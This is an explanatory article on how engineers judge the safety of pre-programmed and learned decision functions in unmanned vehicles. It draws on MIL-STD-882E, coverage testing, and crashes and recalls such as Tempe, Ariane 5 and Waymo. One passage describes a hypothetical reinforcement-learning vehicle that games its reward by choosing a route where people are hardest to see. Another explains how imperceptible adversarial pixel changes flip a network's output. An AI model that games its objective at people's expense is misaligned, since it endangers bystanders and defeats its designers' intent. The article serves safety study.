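# Safety analysis of AI decision functions in unmanned systems

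## How is pre-programmed software in an unmanned system judged safe?

An unmanned system is a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or robot that operates partly or fully without direct human control, within set limits. Examples include remotely piloted aircraft, mine-hunting boats and delivery robots. Each has a decision function, the part of the software that selects what the system does next, such as its path, mode or target. Programmers traditionally wrote this function in full, but developers now often fit it to data or rewards, producing a learned function whose behaviour nobody wrote down as rules. Safety analysis of AI decision functions establishes whether a system that contains one is acceptably safe. It starts from methods that engineers built for pre-programmed logic, software whose states, transitions and order of events people specified in advance.

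### Terms and an example vehicle

Most of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). A mishap is an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property, or the environment. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a causal factor is a mechanism that causes the hazard. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. Engineers call a function safety-significant if its failure or wrong action could contribute to a mishap.

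A state is a condition that the system can be in, a mode is a way of operating it, and a transition is a change from one state or mode to another. According to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), designers view the system in terms of states and users view it in terms of modes, and whether a state is safe depends on the mode and the surroundings. For example, driving at walking pace is acceptable on an empty road but may not be in a crowd.

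Guidance for designers often takes the form of precepts, which are general safety objectives that guide management, operation or design without dictating a solution. *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick, 2016), a briefing from the US Navy's Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, sorts them into programmatic precepts for programme managers, operational precepts for the system's users, and design precepts for its builders.

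The example throughout is an invented uncrewed ground vehicle, with invented numbers, that carries supplies between a store and a workshop across a yard where people walk. It weighs 400 kilograms loaded and has a top speed of 2 metres per second. It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so its stopping distance from top speed is 2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 3 metres. A laser scanner scans the space ahead, and the designers chose 5 metres as the distance at which the vehicle must give way, which leaves a margin of 2 metres.

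The mishap to avoid with this vehicle is a collision that injures somebody. The hazard is that the vehicle drives itself while a person stands close in front of it. Worn brakes, a dirty scanner lens and a mistake in the software are possible causal factors.

### The transition table

Engineers usually write pre-programmed logic of this kind as a finite state machine. It consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of inputs Σ, a start state q₀ and a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, which gives exactly one next state for each pair of current state and input. For a small machine, δ fits in a table.

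The vehicle has five modes, and each corresponds to one state of the machine. In parked, the start state, the brake is on and the motor is off. In transit the vehicle drives itself along a fixed route. In yield it stands still and waits for the space ahead to clear, in stopped it stands still and waits for the operator, and in manual the operator drives it by remote control. Four events can reach the software:

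- start: the operator orders a journey, or orders the vehicle to resume one.
- person: the scanner finds an object at least 30 centimetres tall within 5 metres. The software treats every such object as a person.
- clear: the scanner has passed its self-test and has found no such object within 5 metres for three seconds. It repeats this report every second while the condition holds.
- override: the operator presses the override button.

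In a first draft of the table, each row might be a current mode, each column an event, and each cell the next mode.

| Current mode | start | person | clear | override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parked | yield | parked | parked | manual |
| transit | transit | yield | transit | stopped |
| yield | yield | yield | transit | stopped |
| stopped | transit | stopped | stopped | manual |
| manual | manual | manual | manual | parked |

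Five modes and four events make 20 cells, and an analyst can read every one. An empty cell would mean nobody had decided how the vehicle responds to that event in that mode, and two entries in one cell would mean the design gives conflicting responses. The draft has neither fault. Each cell also looks sensible on its own. For example, "start" in stopped mode sets the vehicle moving again, which is presumably what the operator wants.

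The analyst must then check whether any sequence of events leads to the hazard, defined here as transit while the latest scanner report is "person". The mode alone does not record the latest report, so the analyst pairs each of the five modes with each of the two possible reports. This makes 10 combinations, and four events for each gives 40 steps to check. Starting from parked with "clear" as the latest report, the analyst marks every combination that a single event can lead to, then every combination that can follow from those, until no new ones appear.

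The draft table allows all 10 combinations, including the hazardous one. Four events are enough to reach it: start, person, override, start. The vehicle goes from parked to yield, stays there as somebody walks up, goes to stopped when the operator presses override, and drives towards that person when the operator presses start again. The fault is in the cell for "start" in stopped. If the designers change its entry from transit to yield, the vehicle must wait for a new "clear" before it moves.

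After the correction, the vehicle enters transit only when it receives a "clear" report in yield, and it leaves transit whenever it receives a "person" report. The latest report in transit is therefore always "clear", so the hazardous combination is no longer reachable. The other nine combinations still are.

This result holds for sequences of any length. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences of twenty events, about 1.1 trillion, which is too many for any test team to run. The 40 steps cover them all because a sequence of any length only moves the vehicle among the same 10 combinations. Pre-programmed logic appeals to safety analysts mainly because they can check a short, complete list of steps instead of an unlimited number of journeys.

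The result covers only the logic. It assumes the scanner's reports are true, so whether the scanner detects a child behind a crate needs separate evidence. In manual mode, the table relies on the operator to protect anyone in front of the vehicle. A correct table also does not guarantee that the programmers implemented it correctly.

### How much analysis the software needs

An unmanned system has many functions, and a programme cannot examine them all with equal care. MIL-STD-882E provides a way to grade them. The Department of Defense issued this edition in May 2012, and the categories and tables below come from it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the version of 27 September 2023 as active. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that this change dealt with mitigating civilian harm, that a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in the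 standard, and that a full revision was one option under consideration.

The process has eight elements. A programme documents its approach, identifies the hazards, assesses the risk of each, identifies ways to reduce it, reduces it, verifies the reduction, obtains formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and manages that risk while the system is in service. Designers must look for remedies in a fixed order. They first try to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design, then to change the design so that a mishap becomes less severe or less likely, then to add engineered safety features, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

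To assess a risk the analyst begins with severity, which has four categories. Each has several alternative criteria, and one is enough.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
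| 3 Marginal | injury or illness that costs one or more working days | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | injury or illness that costs no working day | under $100,000 |

There are matching criteria for environmental damage. A collision with the supply vehicle could kill somebody, so its severity is catastrophic.

For a mechanical part, the analyst next rates the probability of a mishap on a scale from frequent to improbable, with a separate level for hazards that the designers have eliminated. If the vehicle's brakes come from a supplier with years of failure records, the analyst can estimate how often they will fail. A catastrophic mishap is high risk if it is likely to occur at some time in the life of an item, and medium risk if it is so unlikely that it may never occur.

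This scheme does not work for software. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine at best, and rules out historical data as a basis for it. Software does not wear out the way brake pads do, where a failure rate can be measured from a thousand similar pads. The faulty cell in the draft table produces the hazard every time somebody presses the buttons in the wrong order, and may do no harm for years until then.

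Analysts therefore replace probability with the software control category, a grade from 1 to 5 of how much control the software has over the hazard.

In the standard's category 1 ("autonomous"), the software controls safety-significant hardware, and neither a person nor another device has a predetermined way to detect an error and intervene safely. Category 2 ("semi-autonomous") covers software that leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, as well as displays that call for immediate operator action. In category 3 ("redundant fault tolerant"), the software issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, and several independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition. Category 4 ("influential") software supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator has to act on it to avoid a mishap. Category 5 software has no safety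 impact.

Whether software counts as "autonomous" in this scheme doesn't depend on its intelligence. A ten-line timer that releases a brake belongs in category 1 if nothing can catch its errors in time, while a large neural network that suggests delivery schedules to a dispatcher might belong in category 4.

Severity and control category together give the software criticality index, from 1 for the software that needs the most scrutiny to 5 for software that needs none on safety grounds. This is the full matrix:

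| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The supply vehicle's transition logic controls the motor and the steering. No independent device catches its errors, so it falls into category 1, and because a mishap could be catastrophic, its index is 1. If the designers add a separate proximity switch, wired straight to the brake, that acts early enough to prevent a collision, the logic moves to category 2 but the index stays at 1. To raise the index to 2, they would need the several independent safeguards of category 3, with an operator confirming each command. A much lighter and slower vehicle, whose worst collision would injure someone badly enough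 to miss a few days of work, has an index of 3 even in category 1. In this part of the matrix, reducing the severity of a mishap improves the index more than adding one monitor does, which is consistent with the standard's ranking of remedies.

The index then fixes the level of rigor, the set of analysis and verification tasks that the programme owes to the function.

| Index | Required work | Risk on record if the work is missing |
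|---|---|---|
| 1 | analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | high |
| 2 | analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | serious |
| 3 | analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | medium |
| 4 | safety testing | low |
| 5 | none, once safety engineers have judged the function irrelevant to safety | none |

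The right-hand column discourages programme managers from skipping the required analysis. A manager who does not want to pay for the code analysis of an index 1 function must record a high risk and have someone with the proper authority accept it.

The matrix sets a minimum amount of work. It resembles a risk matrix, but the Department of Defense cautions that it does not assess risk. The tasks for index 1 are meant to raise confidence that the software will perform as specified and to remove some of the ways it could contribute to a hazard, but they do not establish a failure rate. The procedure presupposes a written specification against which an analyst can compare the code.

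### What the most rigorous level demands of the code

MIL-STD-882E describes the tasks for each index in a single line. A companion guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), gives the details. The guide's task table is a preferred list, which the buyer and the developer may adjust if they record their reasons. The guide labels the testing tasks discussed here as best practice.

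At the most rigorous level, engineers trace every path through a safety function to check that it ends in the desired outcome and that no unused code remains. They also verify that every variable and functional statement in the safety-critical modules has a predefined behaviour. At the two most rigorous levels, testers also enter out-of-range or invalid values, start the system under failure conditions, and try to trigger transitions that the design forbids. For example, a tester would try to make the supply vehicle go straight from stopped to transit. At the three most rigorous levels, testers must repeat all the tests of a safety-significant function after programmers change it.

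The guide also grades tests by how much of the code's structure they exercise. Levels 1 to 3 require statement coverage, in which the tests run every statement at least once. Levels 1 and 2 also require condition/decision coverage, and level 1 also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false test in the code, and a decision is the whole expression that combines the conditions.

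The vehicle's software should send "clear" only if two conditions are both true. Condition A is that the scanner has found nothing within 5 metres for three seconds. Condition B is that the scanner has passed its self-test, which is needed because a blind scanner also finds nothing. Now suppose a programmer joined the two conditions with "or" instead of "and".

| A: nothing found | B: self-test passed | Correct result (A and B) | Faulty result (A or B) |
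|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | clear | clear |
| true | false | no report | clear |
| false | true | no report | clear |
| false | false | no report | no report |

A single test with both conditions true achieves statement coverage because it runs the statement that sends the report, but the faulty code passes it. Condition/decision coverage requires each condition to take both values and the decision to have both outcomes. One test with both conditions true and another with both false are enough. The faulty code passes these tests too, because "and" and "or" give the same results in both cases.

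MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the other stays fixed. For A, the tester compares true/true with false/true, and for B, true/true with true/false. These comparisons need three tests, and the faulty code fails two of them. In one of those two, the dangerous case, the scanner has failed its self-test and detects nothing, and the code clears the vehicle to drive.

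MC/DC also requires fewer tests than checking every combination of values. A decision with n independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC often needs only n + 1 tests. For ten conditions, that means as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

MC/DC measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the existing code. If the designers never thought to require a scanner self-test, the rule would contain only condition A, two tests would give full coverage, and the vehicle would still drive off with a failed scanner. Hazard analysis and requirements review have to find such omissions, and they depend on the imagination of the people doing them.

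### The assumption behind the precepts

These methods all work on something a person has written down, whether a table cell, a requirement, a statement or a condition. For a long time this hardly needed saying, but the US defence safety community stated it in print when it reviewed its own guidance for unmanned systems.

Work on that guidance began around 2003, when the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense responsible for acquisition ordered a common set of safety precepts for military robots. About 80 experts took part in six working groups, one of which dealt only with states and modes, and the first guide appeared in 2007. By the mid-2010s, a team from the Navy, Army and Air Force was looking for gaps in the guide. Demmick presented the team's list of six critical gaps in 2016. The sixth, headed "Artificial Intelligence", was a lack of engineering guidance on analysing the safety of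 AI software or functions.

The team suggested new precepts on the use of AI in system decisions because, Demmick wrote, existing precepts concentrated on software transitions that are "pre-programmed and pre-determined to occur with pre-determined sequencing", whereas AI "would potentially impose unpredictability into the equation". Demmick (2015) gave the same rationale in nearly the same words in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, so the team had reached this view at least a year earlier.

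This is weak evidence about AI, because it is a table entry in a conference briefing, qualified by "potentially" and not backed by any incident or test result. It is better evidence about the precepts, because the people responsible for updating them were describing the assumptions behind them. The fifth gap on the list also suggests this. It was a lack of guidance on how to verify and validate autonomous functions by any means beyond the existing levels of rigor, so the team did not expect the tasks described above to be enough.

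### Specified in advance, but not foreseen

People could not always predict what old software would do, so the 2016 finding is not a simple contrast between predictable old software and unpredictable new software. Two well-known accidents involved systems that did what their designers had specified.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, the unit that sends attitude and motion data to the rocket's main computer. Engineers had reused that software from Ariane 4. One routine, which aligned the unit before launch, kept running for a while after lift-off because of an Ariane 4 requirement, although this served no purpose on Ariane 5. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number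 to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The unit shut down, as its designers had specified for such an error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second before. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

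The failure involved no random or learned behaviour. The engineers had considered which variables could overflow. They protected some and left others unprotected because Ariane 4's flight path kept their values small. Structural coverage would not have revealed the mistake, because a conversion contains no condition and any test with an Ariane 4 value would have marked the line as covered. Tests with out-of-range values or Ariane 5's trajectory could have shown it. The backup did not help because it was redundant but not independent, and MIL-STD-882E specifies both for control category 3.

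The supply vehicle has a similar weakness. Its 5-metre limit leaves a margin of 2 metres beyond the stopping distance, but only if the person stands still. Someone walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second, looking at a phone, covers 3.75 metres in the 2.5 seconds the vehicle needs to stop, so the two together would need 6.75 metres. The vehicle hits the walker about 1.6 seconds after the scanner's report, still moving at roughly 0.9 metres per second. All 20 cells of the table are correct, and the proof that transit never follows a "person" report still holds, but the error is in the assumption that people stand still, which the table does not include.

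Conflicting instructions from a collision avoidance system and an air traffic controller led to the Überlingen accident. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a system that coordinates its advice between aircraft so that one crew climbs and the other descends. TCAS issued instructions for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but seconds earlier a controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

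Demmick cites the accident in a footnote to another of the six gaps, on how autonomous systems detect and respond to anomalies. The footnote describes both craft as choosing to descend by different mechanisms and colliding as a result. This is right about the outcome but could suggest that two automatic systems made incompatible choices. TCAS actually gave the two crews compatible advice. That advice conflicted with the instruction of a human controller who did not know about it, and the rules at the time did not make clear enough to crews which instruction took priority. An analyst who examined TCAS by itself would have found that its logic worked as designed.

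Two supply vehicles can get into trouble in a similar way, though with much less deadly results. If they meet head-on in a narrow passage, each scanner reports an object within 5 metres and each vehicle goes into yield. Neither receives a "clear" report, because the other is still there, so both stay where they are until an operator intervenes, perhaps in front of an emergency exit. To find this problem on paper, the analyst has to combine the two vehicles' modes, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Ten vehicles give 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million combinations, which a computer can still handle. But somebody must first think of including the second vehicle, and in the Überlingen case the analysis would have had to include the controller as well.

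Specification did make the cause of the Ariane failure easy to find. The board could name the conversion that failed and the requirement that had kept the routine running, and engineers could repair both. The supply vehicle's collision with the walker can be remedied just as definitely, by raising the limit from 5 metres to 7. The designers change only one number, and the 40 steps of the earlier check still hold.

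## What makes a learned decision function unpredictable?

The supply vehicle's scanner software treats every object at least 30 centimetres tall as a person, so the vehicle also stops for crates, bins and tall weeds. The designers might therefore replace this rule with a learned function that distinguishes people from objects. By this point they have set the limit at 8 metres, slightly more than the 7 metres that a walking person requires.

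In the new design, a camera takes small grey pictures of the space ahead. A neural network, a long calculation whose constants come from training, turns each picture into a person score between 0 and 1. The developers trained it on thousands of pictures that people had labelled 1 if somebody stood within 8 metres and 0 otherwise. The software now sends "person" when the score is above 0.5, instead of when the scanner finds an object closer than 8 metres. It sends "clear" when the camera has passed its self-test and the score has stayed at or below 0.5 for three seconds.

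### The table survives, but its conditions become unreadable

The transition table still has the same five modes, four events and 20 cells, and people chose the entry in every cell. Developers normally freeze a network before release, meaning they stop changing its constants (systems that keep learning after approval raise further problems). A frozen network is normally a fixed function, so the same picture gives the same score. The 40-step check from the original design also still holds, so the vehicle can never be in transit while the latest report is "person".

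Demmick was concerned in 2016 that AI would bring unpredictability into transitions that programmers had determined in advance. That concern only partly applies to this vehicle. Its transitions are as predetermined as before, but the designers no longer have a readable condition for entering each cell. An analyst who read "object closer than 8 metres" knew what the vehicle would do at 7.9 metres and at 8.1. The new condition, "score above 0.5", is just as short, but the analyst has to run the network on a picture of a particular scene to find out whether the scene meets it.

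Nobody can check a learned decision function's output for every possible picture. An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible grey levels, so there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴⁰⁸², possible pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. A computer that had checked a trillion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰ of them. Most of these pictures are meaningless speckle that no camera would record, but an analyst can't list only the realistic ones because nobody has an exact definition of a realistic picture.

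A learned decision function is unpredictable when its possible inputs are too many to list and its rule is too complicated to understand. If the rule is simple, the number of inputs does not matter. For example, a rule that stops the vehicle when the average grey level is above 100 applies to the same 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, but anyone can tell what it will do with each of them.

Even a small network is too complicated in this sense. One that computes 100 intermediate values from the picture and then combines them into a score has 1,000,201 constants: 10,000 × 100 weights and 100 offsets in the first step, and 100 weights and one offset in the second. An engineer can print them all and recompute any score with a calculator. But no constant corresponds to a leg, a coat or a distance of 8 metres, so reading them does not reveal which scenes count as a person.

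*Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a US National Academies committee report, also concludes that a human auditor cannot judge whether a network with billions of such constants is safe or reliable by looking at its code, and that design and code reviews may provide little evidence either way. MIL-STD-882E requires code analysis at index 1, but the code of the supply vehicle's network is a short loop that multiplies and adds. An analyst can confirm that the loop is correct, but it would be equally correct with constants that made the vehicle ignore children.

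### Nondeterminism is a separate problem

A function is nondeterministic if the same input and internal state can give different outputs on different runs. It is unpredictable if people cannot say beforehand what it will do. The person score is unpredictable although it is deterministic. Conversely, a vehicle that chooses at random between two routes is nondeterministic, but the choice doesn't affect safety if analysts have checked both routes.

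Writers on defence AI often merge nondeterminism and unpredictability. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, a set of slides from the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists "non-deterministic" as a characteristic of machine-learning systems. She reasons that their results vary because they learn without explicit programming and draw inferences from new data in operation. But the output of any useful function varies with its data, as a thermostat's does. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can remove much of the nondeterminism from a system and still be unable to predict its behaviour.

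Some nondeterminism is deliberate. A language model, a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computes a number zᵢ for each possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. If such a model plans the supply vehicle's moves and computes 2 for "wait" and 1 for "go", it chooses "go" in 27% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 19% at 0.7. The probability of "go" approaches zero as the temperature does, and at a setting of zero the software always takes the token with the highest number, which engineers call greedy decoding.

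Greedy decoding removes the random draw but not every source of variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With four significant digits, (10,000 − 10,000) + 0.4 gives 0.4, but 10,000 + (−10,000 + 0.4) gives 0 because the sum in brackets rounds to −10,000. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, the order in which they combine the partial results can depend on scheduling and on the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. The differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and all the text after that point may then differ.

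*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding in 12 settings that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. Outputs differed between settings when the models calculated with 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers the variation almost disappeared, so higher precision is a partial remedy, but it requires more memory and computing time.

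The effect on whole tasks can be larger than an average suggests. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline software agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice, with the same prompts and a temperature of zero. Fifteen outcomes changed between the runs, although the total completed only rose from 88 to 91. The agent failed six tasks it had completed the first time and completed nine it had failed. Two runs cannot establish a general rate, and this was an office-style software agent rather than a robot.

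Timing adds variation even when the network is repeatable. If the supply vehicle's camera takes ten pictures a second and a busy processor skips one, the network receives its next picture a tenth of a second later, when the vehicle has moved 20 centimetres. Two journeys that look identical can then produce different series of pictures. Pre-programmed software has the same weakness, but with the scanner rule, a skipped measurement only delays the stop by a tenth of a second. With the learned score, the effect depends on how much the score changes from one picture to the next.

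### Small changes and unfamiliar scenes

According to the National Academies committee, deep networks have the surprising feature that a small change to the input can have a large effect on the output. The committee adds that an attacker can construct changes that people cannot see, and that these often work on several networks trained on different data.

This is possible because many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the person score is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001. If one pixel becomes one grey level brighter, s moves by 0.001, which barely changes the score. If every pixel changes by one level in whichever direction lowers s, the sum falls by 10. A score of 0.993 (s = 5) then becomes 0.007 (s = −5), although no person could tell the two pictures apart. Random changes of the same size mostly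 cancel out and typically move s by only about 0.1, so testers who add random noise to their pictures could wrongly conclude that the function is stable.

The scanner rule also has a sharp boundary, since at 8 metres a difference of one centimetre decides whether the vehicle stops. But the designers chose that boundary, and they know that if the rule stops the vehicle for a person, it will also stop it when that person is closer. Nothing guarantees this for the learned score, which might be 0.6 for a person at 7 metres and 0.4 for the same person at 6.

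Distribution shift, a difference between a function's training data and the data it receives in use, causes errors in another way. Training adjusts the constants until the scores are right for the training pictures, but many sets of constants achieve this, and they produce different scores for other pictures. If everybody in the yard wore a reflective vest when the developers collected the data, a network that detects bright patches at chest height would get nearly every training picture right. It would also pass a test on further pictures from the same weeks. The network might then give a visitor in a dark coat a score of 0.1 every time, with no randomness involved.

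It is hard to prove that distribution shift caused a particular incident. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the vehicle had detected potentially untraversable water. The fault may therefore have been in how the software responded to a correct detection, rather than in a failure to recognise a rare hazard. The form does not give a cause.

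Waymo first responded by narrowing the operating envelope, the stated conditions in which the system is meant and approved to work. It used weather controls and map changes to keep 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads that might flood while it developed a permanent remedy. In another recall that NHTSA published, vehicles could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving until new software was ready. An operator can narrow the envelope before anybody understands why the software failed.

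### The Tempe crash

After a crash in Tempe, Arizona, investigators could trace in detail how unstable classifications affected pre-programmed software. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo carrying an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The system reported no sensor fault during the trip.

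The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, when its radar first detected the woman. From then on the system kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along that lane and static |
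| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Developers normally train such classifiers on data, but the damage came from fixed rules that Uber's engineers had written for using the classifications. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static. The software could assign a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It could also predict that somebody would cross the road away from a crosswalk, but only from the observed speed of an object that it continually classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

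Each rule is defensible if classifications are stable. But her classification changed several times in about four seconds, so the rules kept discarding the evidence that she was moving sideways into the car's lane. The car had enough time to stop. With 3.9 seconds left, it was 243 feet (about 74 metres) from the point of impact. The software allowed braking to increase by 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7 metres per second squared. Within these limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs roughly 42 metres to stop.

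Another rule used up most of the remaining time. If preventing a collision required braking harder than these limits allowed, the software waited one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she did not look up until about one second before the crash. After the delay, the software could not prevent the collision within its limits. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

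The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its safety culture, so the software was not the only cause. But the crash is good evidence about learned functions inside pre-programmed logic, because the record covers every step and none of them required randomness. Uber's later repairs were also changes to written rules. The software now keeps an object's history when its class changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even if it can only reduce the force of a collision.

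An equally reasonable decision could give the supply vehicle a similar fault. To avoid needless stops, its designers might require five pictures in a row with a score above 0.5 before the software sends "person". At ten pictures a second, this adds a delay of only half a second. But if the score drops to 0.4 on every fifth picture, the count never reaches five. The vehicle then drives on towards a person the network has detected in 80% of the pictures, even though all 20 cells of the transition table are correct.

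### Wrong objectives and interacting systems

A learned function can be dangerous even when it makes no mistake about what is in front of it and does what its training rewarded. Suppose the developers let the supply vehicle learn its route by trial and error (reinforcement learning). To reduce delays, they award 10 points for a delivery and deduct 1 for each second in yield. On the open side of the yard, the camera detects people early, and the vehicle waits an average of six seconds per journey and scores 4 points. Behind a row of parked lorries, the camera detects people only when they step out, so the vehicle waits an average of one second and scores 9 points. Training will therefore favour the route behind the lorries, where people are hardest to see.

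A penalty for collisions does not automatically fix this. If one in 1,000 journeys behind the lorries ends in a collision and the penalty is 1,000 points, the average score falls from 9 to 8, which is still twice that of the open route. Even if the open route had no collisions, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000 points for that route to score higher. The developers can calculate this threshold only if they already know how often collisions occur.

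In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense calls this possibility "perverse instantiation" and describes it as an autonomous system causing unintended harm to complete its mission. It lists the unpredictable behaviour of tightly coupled complex systems as a separate challenge. The separation makes sense because a better reward for one vehicle would not prevent problems that arise only when several systems interact.

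Two simple vehicles are enough to produce such trouble. Suppose each does the opposite of what the other did at their last meeting, so it goes if the other yielded and yields if the other went. If one yields and the other goes at their first meeting, they will do the same at every later meeting and never obstruct each other. If both yield at the first meeting, both drive forward at the second and have to brake, both yield at the third, and they keep alternating indefinitely. The vehicles follow the same fixed rule in both cases. An engineer who tests one of them against a driver who always gives way would see nothing wrong. We can work out these patterns because the rule is simple and known, but if each vehicle had learned its response from data, nobody would have a rule to work from.

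Parts of a single vehicle can interact in a similar way. In the United States, drivers must remain stopped for a school bus while it displays flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped correctly for school buses but then drove on too early. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software had long included features to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before. A release of 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting vehicle as an obstruction to the bus, and the older features made the vehicle move.

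Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to this behaviour, and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It is unclear from the form whether the new prediction method was learned, so the case is better evidence about coupling between components than about learning. A reviewer who examined only the unchanged features would have found no new problem.

Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus that was loading pupils and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. The immediate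 error was the assistant's, but the vehicle sent the query because its software had not determined the answer. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator found that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the correction complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. In each incident, a vehicle passed a stopped school bus, but at least two different sequences of events led to this behaviour, and removing one did not remove the other.

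### Language models as planners

In all these vehicles, people still wrote the overall logic, and learned functions supplied some of its inputs. Since about 2022, researchers have also used language models to choose the sequence of actions itself. An operator types an instruction such as "follow the main road", and the model selects one action after another until it marks the task complete. Models that also process pictures and output movements are called vision-language-action models. Demmick's description fits these systems much better, because nobody has written a table of the steps they may take or the order of those steps.

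The reliability of a learned decision function depends heavily on how much it has to decide. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general-purpose models as pilots of a simulated drone. Each model received one instruction and the latest camera images, and chose a direction and a distance for every move. Most missions allowed 20 moves. The main test had 30 missions, such as reading a number plate or dropping a package next to a tent, and each model attempted every mission three times at a temperature of 0.7. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 34.8% of attempts, while people succeeded in 84.4%. A version of Gemini built for robotics reached 32.2%. GPT-5.4 reached 2.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.3%, although both are strong general models, so performance on other tasks was a poor guide to performance here.

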